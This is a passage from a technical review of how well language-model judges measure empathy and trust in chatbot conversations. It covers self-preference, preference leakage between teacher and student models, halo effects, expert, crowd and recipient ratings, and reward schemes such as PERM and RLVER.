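In contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared in a blind test designed to remove differences in writing style. Together, the two results suggest that models respond to a familiar way of writing. If a labelling model tends to open with "That sounds really hard", it may score replies that open this way too highly, whoever wrote them. Chae and colleagues also found that telling a model that a choice was its own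 raised the score even when this was false, so a labelling prompt should leave out who wrote each reply.

The studies of supportive dialogue give less reason to worry that a model will overrate its own dialogues. GPT-5-Nano gave its own counselling dialogues an average of 4.45, while GLM-5, an unrelated model, gave them 4.69. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, GPT-4o's scores differed from people's by about as much on its own dialogues as on other chatbots'. These are small checks on a few models, and using a labelling model from another family is an easy precaution.

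### Leakage through training data

A chatbot from another family may still have learned from the labelling model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained small "student" models on the answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students. If a student wins 60% of its comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is, its own teacher's figure is a fifth higher than the 50% average. The leakage score averages this excess over both students, so it would be 20% if the other student's results were the same.

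| How the judge was related to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| Same series as the model that wrote them | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Chose between pairs of replies for DPO training | 5.2% |

These figures are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. The DPO result is the most relevant to AI labels, because in that case the large model only chose between replies instead of writing them. Its leakage of 5.2% is fairly mild, but leakage tended to be worse for subjective questions than for questions with a definite answer.

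The large models could not reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small classifier assigned 82.4% of replies to the correct one of three students, so the replies evidently carried traces of the teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, with a newer Gemini model as a judge.

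If a developer trains a chatbot on GPT-4o's empathy labels and then scores it with GPT-4o, a higher empathy score may partly reflect a style the two models share. An unrelated model would be a better final judge, and human raters would be better than either.

### Correcting the labels with a human sample

A developer who has users' ratings of even 100 dialogues can compare the judge's scores with them directly and no longer needs the bound. The estimated correlation would be rough, since an observed value of 0.41 would have a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.56.

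The same sample can correct a chatbot's average score:

corrected average = average of all model labels + average of (human rating − model label) in the sample

In the data from She and colleagues, the correction for GPT-o3-pro is −0.97, and for Swallow it is +0.86. Averaged over all four systems it is only +0.12, so a developer who pooled them would conclude that Gemini's labels were nearly right. Each system needs its own sample, or a correction that varies with the score. A straight line fitted to the four pairs of averages gives

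human average ≈ 2.41 + 0.35 × model average

and comes within 0.2 points of the crowd's average for every system, though a line will often fit four points well. The small slope means that Gemini exaggerated the differences between systems. But such a line never changes the order of the scores. It still puts GPT-o3-pro ahead of DeepSeek, and it turns a hundred identical 5s into a hundred identical 4.1s.

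How much the model labels add to the human sample depends on b. If model labels are plentiful and the developer weights them as well as possible, n human ratings combined with them give an average as precise as n/(1 − b²) human ratings would alone. 100 human ratings become worth about 278 when b = 0.80 but only about 120 when b = 0.41, so weak labels save very little human work.

Human ratings can also correct a model's choices between replies. Li and colleagues used pairs of replies that people had already judged, with one reply in each pair from a model related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that reply than wrongly rejected it. Adjusting GPT-4's choices with a separate held-out set reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3. Having GPT-4 reason first reduced the gap only to 15.6, and prompting it differently or paraphrasing the replies did not reduce the gap.

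It is less clear how to combine the two kinds of label in training. Lee and colleagues found that combining them was no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other set-ups might work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites newer work by Xia and colleagues, which gives conditions under which many biased AI labels and a few good human ones are enough to recover people's preferences. A developer could also use AI labels for some qualities and human ratings for others, as Bai and colleagues did, and save the human ratings for impressions that a model has judged badly, such as empathy.

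Using several labelling models from different families also helps. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and that disagreement between models was a useful sign of strong self-preference. Human ratings are therefore especially valuable for dialogues on which the models disagree. Some of the dialogues that people rate should still be chosen at random, because the models could agree on a wrong label if they shared a bias, such as overrating cheerful advice.

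## Whether the judge can tell empathy and trust from general liking

A judge can agree fairly well with people's ratings on every dimension without telling the dimensions apart. Suppose users' ratings depend mostly on how much they liked the chat, with a small adjustment for each question. A judge could then estimate how much they liked it and give that number as its score for empathy, trust and everything else.

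The more strongly the ratings correlate with one another, the better a judge could predict them from general liking alone. In the simplest model, each rating is an overall impression plus something specific to that dimension, and any two dimensions have the same correlation r. The overall impression then has a correlation of √r with each rating. If r is 0.80, a judge that captured the overall impression perfectly, and nothing else, would have a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings on every dimension.

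### Correlations among the twelve ratings

吉田 and colleagues report in an appendix that users' ratings of Respeak (wanting to talk again), Humanness, Ease, Enjoyability and Empathetic in the Japanese data correlate with one another at 0.8 or more. They suggest that all five contribute to an overall impression. Their judge's correlations with users on these dimensions ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. A judge that measured only the overall impression could have done at least as well, so these figures can't show that their judge distinguishes empathy from enjoyment.

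Trust is not among the five, and the text of the appendix does not give its correlation with the overall impression. A judge whose scores reflect only the overall impression cannot agree with trust ratings better than the overall impression does. If that correlation were 0.95, general liking would be enough to explain the judge's 0.89 for trust, but if it were 0.70, the judge's agreement would have to come partly from something specific to trust.

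English data show a similar pattern. In *FineD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) analysed chatbot dialogues that five people had each rated on eleven qualities, including overall quality. Every pair of qualities correlated positively, from 0.38 to 0.88. Likeability and informativeness correlated at 0.82, perhaps because people like knowledgeable chatbots. They then built separate scorers for coherence, likeability and topic depth, and a combination of the three matched human ratings more closely than any one alone. Choosing a judge only by its agreement with human ratings can therefore favour one that blends the dimensions.

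Ratings of different dimensions may overlap partly because raters are asked about whole conversations. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) compared several ways of rating 400 conversations, and tested whether each dimension improved predictions of users' overall quality ratings when the other dimensions were already included. Ratings of whole dialogues overlapped a lot. Yes-or-no labels for each turn, such as whether the reply showed an understanding of someone's emotions, gave more distinct information. But labeling each turn took about 15 minutes per dialogue, compared with three for rating the whole dialogue, and the labels describe what the chatbot did, which may differ from what the user felt.

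### Holding enjoyment fixed

An invented example shows how a good correlation can mislead. Suppose users' empathy and enjoyment ratings correlate at 0.80, and two judges each produce an empathy score. A partial correlation estimates how strongly a score is related to empathy among chats that users enjoyed equally:

(r(J,E) − r(J,N) · r(E,N)) / √((1 − r(J,N)²)(1 − r(E,N)²))

Here J is the judge's score, E is users' empathy rating and N is their enjoyment rating.

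| Correlation of the judge's empathy score with | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Users' empathy | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Users' enjoyment | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Users' empathy, with enjoyment held fixed | 0 | 0.54 |
| Users' enjoyment, with empathy held fixed | 0.88 | 0.54 |

For judge A, the top of the fraction is 0.76 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0, so its 0.76 comes entirely from enjoyment. For judge B, the top is 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.17, and dividing by 0.316 gives 0.54.

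Judge B's scores reflect something about empathy that enjoyment doesn't cover. But their link with enjoyment is just as strong when empathy is held fixed, so they may still measure general liking, which includes some empathy and some enjoyment. Passing this test against one other dimension is therefore not enough to show that a judge measures empathy specifically.

A stricter test is whether, across many chats, the gap between the judge's empathy and trust scores predicts the gap between users' own ratings. Mira, for example, gave the chat she had before her interview 8 for empathy and 4 for trust. A judge that gives it 6 for both is only two points off each time, but its scores don't show that she rated the chat higher for empathy than for trust.

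However, such differences between ratings are noisy. If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.80, the reliability of their difference is only (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. By the square-root rule for unreliable ratings, even a perfect judge would correlate with the difference at only about 0.50. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the judge ignores the distinction, because the ratings may be too noisy.

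### The correlations that are missing

To check for general liking, a validator needs the correlation of every judge score with every human rating. Yoshida and colleagues give only the matching pairs. For three of their dimensions, the table looks like this:

| Judge's score | Users' Empathetic | Users' Trust | Users' Enjoyability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.85 | not reported | not reported |
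| Trust | not reported | 0.89 | not reported |
| Enjoyability | not reported | not reported | 0.79 |

The study reports only 12 of the 144 entries in the full table for twelve dimensions. The team could compute the rest without new ratings, since it already has every score and rating for the 160 test dialogues.

If the judge distinguishes the dimensions, the figure for each judge score and its matching user rating should be the highest in its row and column. If the judge's trust score predicts users' empathy ratings as well as its empathy score does, the two scores are interchangeable. Reporting the correlations between the judge's own scores would also help. If users' empathy and enjoyment ratings correlate at 0.80 but the judge's scores for them correlate at 0.98, the judge separates the two dimensions less than users do. This can happen even when training works as intended. If a transcript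 contains good evidence of how much the user liked the chat but little evidence of how much they trusted it, the trust prediction with the smallest squared error relies mostly on liking.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of one missing entry, the correlation between the judge's empathy score and users' enjoyment ratings. If users' empathy and enjoyment ratings correlate at exactly 0.80, this correlation could be anywhere from 0.36 to almost 1. The top of that range is implausible, because even the judge's enjoyment score had a correlation of only 0.79 with users' enjoyment ratings. If the empathy score predicts enjoyment no better than that, its correlation with empathy is at least 0.59 when enjoyment is held fixed. The judge is therefore probably not like judge A, but it could still be like judge B, which would be consistent with its high scores for dull but natural replies.

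### An audit of halo in essay judges

Halo is the part of the agreement between dimensions that comes from the rater rather than from what is rated. It is hard to isolate because good work is often good in several ways. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), for instance, analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on five criteria and found that correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on a single underlying factor. Style may have influenced GPT-4o's judgements of correctness, or the correct answers may have been better written.

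In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the two in a pre-registered audit, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve prompted language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies, three times each. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicted every score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency, then measured halo by how strongly the differences between actual and predicted scores correlated across competencies. For example, a judge that gives an essay higher scores than predicted for both grammar and argument would add to its halo.

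The language models averaged 0.264 and trained human raters averaged 0.148, so the models appeared to show more halo. The difference was slightly larger than the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set. But the human raters had scored different essays, written in English, on different traits. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the models score the same English essays on the same traits, and analysed models and people together.

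| English essays | Language models: median (range) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The direction reversed, and no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. This is partly because the human figures rose, from 0.00–0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed people alone to 0.36–0.59 in the joint analysis. The residuals depend on the estimate of each essay's quality. When that estimate used only people's scores, it absorbed much of their overall impression. Including eleven models probably moved it towards the models' scores, and people's departures from those scores then counted as halo.

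Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was planned after the first result was known. The audit doesn't give good reason to think models show more halo than people, or firm evidence that they show less. It also covered only prompted models scoring essays, so its figures can't be transferred to a fine-tuned judge of conversations.

In the audit, having six of the cheaper models score each competency in a separate call reduced halo but did not eliminate it. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its language models judge one criterion at a time in its main runs, following advice based on halo research dating back to 1920.

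Yoshida and colleagues' judge already scores each dimension separately, but this can't remove a halo effect it learned from its labels. If liking the chat raised all of a user's answers on the questionnaire, the judge would learn to reproduce that pattern.

### General and specific kinds of empathy

Empathy can itself be divided into dimensions, which raises the same problem of overlap. Suh and colleagues asked users about seven, including whether the chatbot understood their feelings, grasped their perspective and showed interest. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) includes a framework with at least nine parts.

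Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analysed 672 conversations from the seven-dimension data before training chatbots to adapt their empathy to the task. Users' average empathy ratings correlated with satisfaction at 0.64, more strongly than any single dimension did. The researchers also prompted GPT-4 to classify the chatbot's messages as empathetic or not. Its answers matched users' average empathy ratings better than their ratings on any single dimension. The researchers concluded that language models have a general understanding of empathy but lack a detailed grasp of its dimensions.

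The evidence for this is weak because GPT-4 was only asked whether the messages were empathetic. The prompt didn't mention any of the seven dimensions, so GPT-4 had no chance to distinguish them. An answer to a general question should match a general average best, even if the model could have answered seven specific questions well.

The result for satisfaction has a simple statistical explanation too. Averaging cancels out some of what is peculiar to each rating. If seven dimensions each correlated at 0.52 with satisfaction and at 0.60 with one another, their average would correlate at 0.64 with satisfaction, even if users were drawing real distinctions between the seven.

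Shayegani and colleagues also trained a reward model on the users' ratings, and its scores correlated with those ratings at 0.43. The model gave each conversation a single empathy score, so it doesn't test specific dimensions either. The researchers suggest studying the seven dimensions in more depth. A direct test would ask the same judge a separate question about each dimension and fill in the seven-by-seven table.

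### Chats that are good on every dimension

However, a conversation can be good or bad in many ways at once. A chatbot that keeps repeating itself is less enjoyable, less natural and harder to talk to, so users who rate it low on all three are not making an error. Some questions also have closely related answers, since people who enjoyed a chat will usually want another. A judge's scores for such questions and qualities should therefore be related too.

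The chatbot averages that Sugiyama and colleagues published support this reply to some extent. Across the six chatbots that they fine-tuned on a single kind of conversation, average Trust and Empathetic ratings correlate at 0.97. The same 32 people rated every chatbot, so differences in their generosity can't explain why some chatbots did better on both. But people who liked a chatbot for one reason may have rated it higher on everything else, and averaging over people would not remove this halo effect. Averages also tend to correlate more strongly than ratings of individual chats.

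In the same data, users evidently judged whether a chatbot had a topic separately from whether they trusted it. Sugiyama and colleagues tested their persona chatbot with and without profile sentences. Its average Trust rating was 2.22 with the profile and 4.09 without it, and Enjoyability was 3.47 with it and 5.50 without. Topic, which is about whether the system seemed to have something it wanted to discuss, hardly changed, at 5.03 with the profile and 5.38 without. The researchers explain that the profile gave the chatbot concrete topics but also made it repeat nearly the same content.

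Dialogues with these two versions would make a good test. A judge that follows general liking should give the version with the profile a much lower Topic score, which users did not do. The judge may well pass, since its Topic scores had a correlation of 0.77 with users' scores.

### Edited dialogues that would separate the explanations

Finding natural examples for every pair of dimensions would be hard, so a researcher could also write them. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 kinds of edit to generated text, each aimed at one aspect of quality, and found that language models confused the criteria. Related qualities need separate edits, as the edited pairs used by Chen and colleagues show. Their judges detected claims that had been widened to cover more cases 12 percentage points more often than claims that had been stated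 too strongly. A single figure for overclaiming would have hidden this difference.

For empathy and trust, the researcher could vary sympathy and overclaiming independently in the chatbot's last message to Mira:

| | Modest advice | Overclaiming advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | "That question makes a lot of people anxious. Naming a figure first often helps." | "That question makes a lot of people anxious. Naming a figure first always helps." |
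| Matter-of-fact | "That question comes up in a lot of interviews. Naming a figure first often helps." | "That question comes up in a lot of interviews. Naming a figure first always helps." |

A different group of people would rate each version for both empathy and trust, and the judge would score all four versions. Suppose "always" lowers people's trust ratings but not their empathy ratings, while the sympathetic opening changes empathy ratings but not trust ratings. The judge's scores should then change in the same way. If each edit changes the judge's empathy and trust scores by similar amounts, the judge is measuring general liking.

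People's ratings might also rise and fall together. If "always" lowers their empathy ratings even though the sympathetic sentence remains, that would suggest a halo effect in the ratings themselves, unless people find overclaiming insensitive. A judge that reproduced this pattern would predict users' ratings correctly, but its empathy score would partly measure how sound the advice seemed.

If people's ratings have a standard deviation of two points, about 500 people, split evenly between the four versions, would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect from either edit. The researcher would need to spread those people over many different conversations, because one message to one user is not enough to judge a reward model.

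## Whose impression the judge should match

Different people can rate the same chat very differently. Suppose Mira tells the chatbot that she is dreading her interview, and it asks, "Is there a friend you could practise with?" Mira finds this kind and gives it 8 for empathy. A stranger who reads the transcript gives it 7. Someone who trains helpline volunteers gives it 4, because the chatbot is passing Mira on to somebody else just when she has turned to it. A judge can't reproduce all three ratings, so the developer has to choose whose ratings it should match.

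The case for Mira's rating is that the impression is hers. If the question is whether she felt understood, she knows the answer, and others have to guess because they can't see what she left out of her messages or how she felt when the reply arrived.

Lay readers have the practical advantage that many of them can rate the same chat, while only one person can report how it felt to be in it. Researchers can then average out the effect of one reader's mood and measure how well the readers agree. Lay readers are also probably closer than specialists to ordinary users in what they find kind.

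Experts may notice faults that Mira and the readers miss. In a Northwestern University news release, *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), the researcher Matthew Groh argues that communicating empathy is a skill, and that people who have not practised it can't truly recognise it in a conversation. He also warns of over-validation, such as avoiding a hard truth by telling people they did everything right. Users may like such replies without being helped by them. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026) makes a similar point about medicine. Across ten studies, AI-written replies were rated about one standard deviation more empathetic than physicians' replies, but the effects on trust and safety are still unknown.

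### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same conversations

Kumar, Groh and colleagues compared these groups in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. The paper came out as a preprint in 2025, and Northwestern University announced its publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 11 February 2026. The figures below are from the preprint.

The researchers took 50 text conversations from each of four data sets. In each conversation, one side described a problem and a person tried to help. Each data set had its own framework, a list of questions about the supporter's replies, and there were 21 questions in total. Three communication experts answered every question for the relevant conversations, as did three language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crowdworkers had rated the same conversations. The three models gave similar ratings,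 so the main analysis uses Gemini's.

The table shows weighted kappas for some of the questions. The first column of figures gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other two give the kappas for Gemini and the crowd, each compared with the median of the three experts' ratings.

| What the question asks about the supporter | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
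|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Expressed warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Showed an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median over all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

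The preprint gives the crowd's median as 0.33 in its results but 0.20 in its discussion. The median of the 21 published values is 0.33, so 0.20 appears to be a mistake.

Experts agreed most on behaviour that is visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed less on whether a reply communicated understanding, and Gemini's agreement with them followed much the same pattern. The researchers conclude that language models are generally reliable at judging empathic communication where experts are.

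The medians of 0.58 and 0.60 make Gemini look like a fourth expert, but this flatters it. Each expert was compared with one colleague, while Gemini was compared with the median of three, which is a steadier target. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, and two experts agree at 0.58, then a new expert should agree with the average of three others at about

0.58 / √((1 + 2 × 0.58)/3) ≈ 0.68

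Gemini's 0.60 is therefore a little below expert level, though still far above the crowd.

Gemini also received several pages of guidance in its prompt, based on the researchers' reading of the literature, followed by three examples with the experts' scores. The crowdworkers saw no examples of these experts' scoring. The experts were authors of the study, and one had trained with another, so part of their agreement may come from a shared school of thought. The result is good evidence that a model can apply an expert standard when given guidance and examples, but weaker evidence that models understand empathy better than lay people do. All the supporters were human, so the result doesn't directly show how well Gemini would judge a chatbot's replies.

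The weakest result is the 0.17 for dismissing emotions. GPT-4o and Claude scored 0.14 at most. The experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations, even though kappa can be low when few replies are dismissive. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated emotions, encouraged elaboration or demonstrated understanding. Newer models may be better at spotting such replies. A developer who wants a judge to catch harmful replies should test whether it spots dismissive ones before relying on a good average.

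The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions, while the experts judged the words. The workers who rated one of the data sets had up to an hour of training, but they still found strong signs of understanding in 50% of the conversations, compared with 20% for the experts.

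Lay people may still be able to recognise skilled support. In a later experiment, reported in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), participants reliably judged that replies meeting expert criteria expressed more empathy. Perhaps it is easier to recognise a good reply than to give it the same rating an expert would.

### Overlap in the experts' own ratings

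The experts did not always distinguish the questions from one another. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in one rating that the other ratings can predict. A value above 10 means that they predict more than 90% of it. The factor was above 10 for all three questions in one framework and for eight of the nine in another, which asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen.

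The smaller framework asks about empathy, relevance and fluency, which ought to be easier to separate. Agreement between experts on fluency was only 0.28, yet each expert's fluency rating could be predicted almost entirely from their empathy and relevance ratings. This looks like a halo effect, so replacing users with experts doesn't stop general liking from influencing the ratings.

### What the people seeking support reported

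For one of the four data sets, the researchers could also compare the ratings with the recipients' own. People had recorded an account of a difficult situation, received a stranger's written reply, and rated how it made them feel. Six of that framework's nine questions have these self-reports. Across the six, the crowd's ratings agreed with the recipients' at a median kappa of 0.33, and the experts' at only 0.11. (The 0.33 is the same as the crowd's overall agreement with experts by coincidence.)

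Training a judge on expert ratings would make it agree more with experts in supportive communication, but those experts were worse than untrained crowdworkers at matching how the recipients felt.

Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation that is less critical of the experts. Recipients mostly gave scores from 5 to 7, the top of the scale, perhaps because it seems rude to give a stranger's attempt to help a low score. Crowdworkers may have been polite in the same way, which would make the two groups' scores similar without any real agreement about empathy.

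The formula for kappa gives some reason to doubt that this is the whole story. With large disagreements weighted by their square, it is approximately

κ = 2·r·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

where r is the correlation between two groups' ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. If both groups add a point or two to everything out of politeness, r does not change. With an r of zero, kappa is zero however generous both groups are. The crowd's 0.33 therefore means that crowdworkers and recipients tended to give higher ratings to the same replies. Politeness could produce this only if it raised some ratings more than others, for example when the supporter had clearly made an effort.

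Politeness could better explain the experts' low figure. A difference in averages increases kappa's denominator, so experts who ranked the replies exactly as the crowd did could still have a lower kappa because they were stricter. Assuming equal spreads and a crowd average that matched the recipients', the experts' average would have to be about two standard deviations below the recipients' to explain the whole drop from 0.33 to 0.11. That is a large difference, but it is possible when recipients' ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Spearman correlations would help settle this.

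Another explanation is that recipients and crowdworkers care about the same things. Someone who has just described a painful situation may be touched that a stranger took the trouble to answer, even if the answer contains unsolicited advice. An expert who has learned to mark down such advice would miss this. If this explanation is right, the good intentions that the researchers say lay people habitually reward are part of what makes people feel supported.

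The appropriate standard seems to depend on what raters are asked. In this framework, raters had to estimate how far a reply "would make the discloser feel understood". They were predicting the recipient's reaction, so the recipient's own answer is the natural standard, and an expert who disagrees with it has predicted poorly. In a different framework, raters judge whether the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding. An expert who knows what counts as paraphrasing is a better source on that than the recipient. Averaging the two kinds of rating would be a poor compromise, because if Mira gives a reply 8 and the helpline trainer gives it 4, a judge that predicts 6 is accurate about neither her feeling nor the reply's technique.

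The preprint does not report the models' agreement with the recipients, which is the figure a developer would most like to know, and it can't be inferred from the other figures. If the experts' agreement with recipients is 0.11 and Gemini's agreement with the experts is about 0.60, then under the bounds used earlier for AI labels, Gemini's agreement with recipients could be anywhere from about −0.73 to 0.86.

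### Scoring both sides of the exchange

Some developers want the recipient's side in the reward but have no recipients to ask. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, based their reward on a 1981 theory by the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, in which empathy is a cycle: the supporter understands the other person, expresses that understanding, and the other person takes it in. The chatbot first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores four things:

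- resonation (a), or how well the analysis captures the user's feelings and needs
- expression (b), or how well the reply conveys that understanding
- reception (c), or how the user would probably take the reply
- overall quality from a bystander's point of view (q), including clarity, accuracy and brevity

With each score converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the main reward is

3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c) − 0.5·(1 − q)

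The first part is a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Suppose a reply gets 0.8 for both resonation and expression but 0.2 for reception. The ordinary average would be 0.6, but the harmonic mean is 0.4. A bystander score of 0.7 then lowers the result by 0.15, to 0.25. A warm and perceptive reply therefore gets a low score if the user would probably not feel helped by it.

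The reception score comes from a prompt that instructs the model to imagine being the user. The prompt describes how the user might react at each level, from telling the chatbot to stop analysing them to tearing up with gratitude. The top level also requires that the user be eager to continue the conversation, but eagerness is a questionable sign of empathy. If Mira felt understood at midnight and went to sleep, the chat would have succeeded even though she was not eager to continue.

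Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this reward, and its score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, rose from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. The score was 65.6 when they removed reception (the user's imagined reaction) from the reward and 62.3 when they removed resonation (the assessment of the chatbot's analysis), so reception contributed less. Because a language model also scores EQ-Bench3, these figures don't measure how much the reception score would matter to real recipients.

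The team also asked 68 people to read scenarios with two replies and choose the one that showed a better understanding of the user's emotions. They preferred the trained model to the original in 62.5% of comparisons on everyday situations and 68.8% on the harder EQ-Bench3 scenarios. Against a model trained on a general-purpose reward, the figures were 50.0% and 66.7%, so the special empathy reward had no advantage on this question in everyday situations. The participants were lay readers judging replies to somebody else, so the experiment supports the claim that such readers liked the replies but does not show that recipients felt understood.

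### Rewards from a simulated user's emotions

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) went further and based the reward entirely on a simulated recipient's emotional state at the end of the conversation. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with validation-seekers, a language model plays the user, here using the simulator from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). Each character has a personality, background, goal for the conversation and hidden intention. After each of the chatbot's replies, the model writes down the character's inner thoughts and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100.

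In one scenario, the character has a hidden wish for sincere praise and a sense that the other person is determined to support them. The chatbot has to work this out from the conversation.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test with simulated users from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 82.4. The best version wrote out its thoughts before each reply. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the chatbot may partly have learned how DeepSeek-V3 plays a comforted person. When the team made the simulated users stricter and more reserved, the same chatbot scored 59.6.

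A test by other researchers suggests that the improvement is narrower than it looks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the released chatbot on EQ-Bench3, where it scored 61.8, against 60.1 for the model before training. A smaller gain alone is not surprising, because the two tests have different scales and formats, but the method Wang, Zheng and colleagues developed raised the same starting model's score on EQ-Bench3 by 6.5 points, so there was room for a larger gain.

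Wang, Ma and colleagues call the emotion scores "verifiable" because the simulator derives each one through explicit reasoning about the character and the dialogue. In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can check an answer against the correct one, but an emotion score has no such correct answer. Researchers can check that the simulator followed its instructions, but a character can be consistent and still react as no real person would.

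*Sentient Agent as a Judge* reports that the emotion scores align strongly with the simulated users' inner thoughts. This shows that the simulator is coherent, since the same model produced both. Wang, Ma and colleagues also report that the scores correlate strongly with ratings of single replies and with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how a relationship feels. These correlations would be much better evidence than the match with inner thoughts, but only if people, rather than a language model, supplied the ratings and answers.

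Researchers can still use a simulated user's feelings to check whether a chatbot discovers a need they wrote into the scenario. They can also test two chatbots on the same difficult character, which is hard to arrange with people. But it remains an assumption that a person in that position would want praise, or feel better after getting it. Researchers could test this by giving the simulator a real user's background and half of a real conversation, then comparing its predicted rating with the one the user gave. Until then, the emotion score is best treated as another AI label whose correlation with people's ratings is unknown.

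### How well models predict real users' ratings

Users' ratings can be hard to predict, even with thousands of real ratings to learn from. *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations* (Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) used about 13,000 conversations between members of the public and a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa devices. Users could talk about anything, stop when they liked and rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end. The table shows how well several methods predicted those ratings on about 1,300 conversations set aside for the final test.

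| Method | Pearson correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Prompted language model (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.225 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.264 |
| Conversation length and six yes-or-no features | 0.308 |
| Fine-tuned set of smaller, older models | 0.325 |
| All of these combined, except the prompted model | 0.404 |

The six features included whether the user seemed angry, corrected the chatbot or got caught in a loop. Together with the number of turns, they predicted the ratings better than the fine-tuned language model on these conversations, although the language model had done slightly better in earlier tests. The prompted model mostly gave scores of 2 or 3 and never a 5. The researchers suspect that it was comparing a 2023 chatbot with the better ones it had learned from.

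A correlation of 0.404 accounts for about 16% of the variation in users' ratings. A judge with that correlation would pick the better-rated of two conversations with different ratings about 63% of the time. Yoshida and colleagues' larger judge did far better on Japanese chats, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89, although it was about the same size as this language model and was trained on 1,280 dialogues instead of roughly 7,000.

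Several differences could contribute to this gap. The Alexa conversations involved one chatbot, so they probably varied less in quality than chats with many systems. The models saw only transcripts of speech, which leave out the user's tone of voice. Members of the public may also use a five-point scale less consistently than paid workers who fill in a long questionnaire, which would limit how closely any judge's scores could correlate with their ratings. The Alexa users gave only one overall rating, so the study can't show whether felt empathy or trust would be easier to predict.

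Ratings from real users are also an incomplete sample of their impressions. Conforto-López and colleagues could use only conversations that someone had chosen to rate, and they excluded the shortest ones, whose ratings tended to be very high or very low. The judge's data therefore left out users who gave up in disgust after two turns, even though they had a clear impression of the chatbot.

### The effect of an AI label

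A recipient's impression also depends on who they think is talking. The study that supplied the Perceived Empathy conversations, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, reports in its title that AI can help people feel heard but that "an AI label diminishes this impact". *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) found that even when a reply was attributed to a person, participants rated it less empathetic and less supportive if they suspected that AI had helped with it. The effects held across different reply lengths, delays and several language models. People who wanted emotional engagement also consistently chose a human over an AI.

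A judge that sees only the transcript can't account for who the rater believes wrote a reply. Suppose Mira would give a reply 8 for empathy if she thought a careers adviser had written it, but 6 if she knew it came from a chatbot. The words are identical, so the judge must give the same score in both cases. If it were trained on equal numbers of each, it would predict about 7, which is too low for the adviser and too high for the chatbot.

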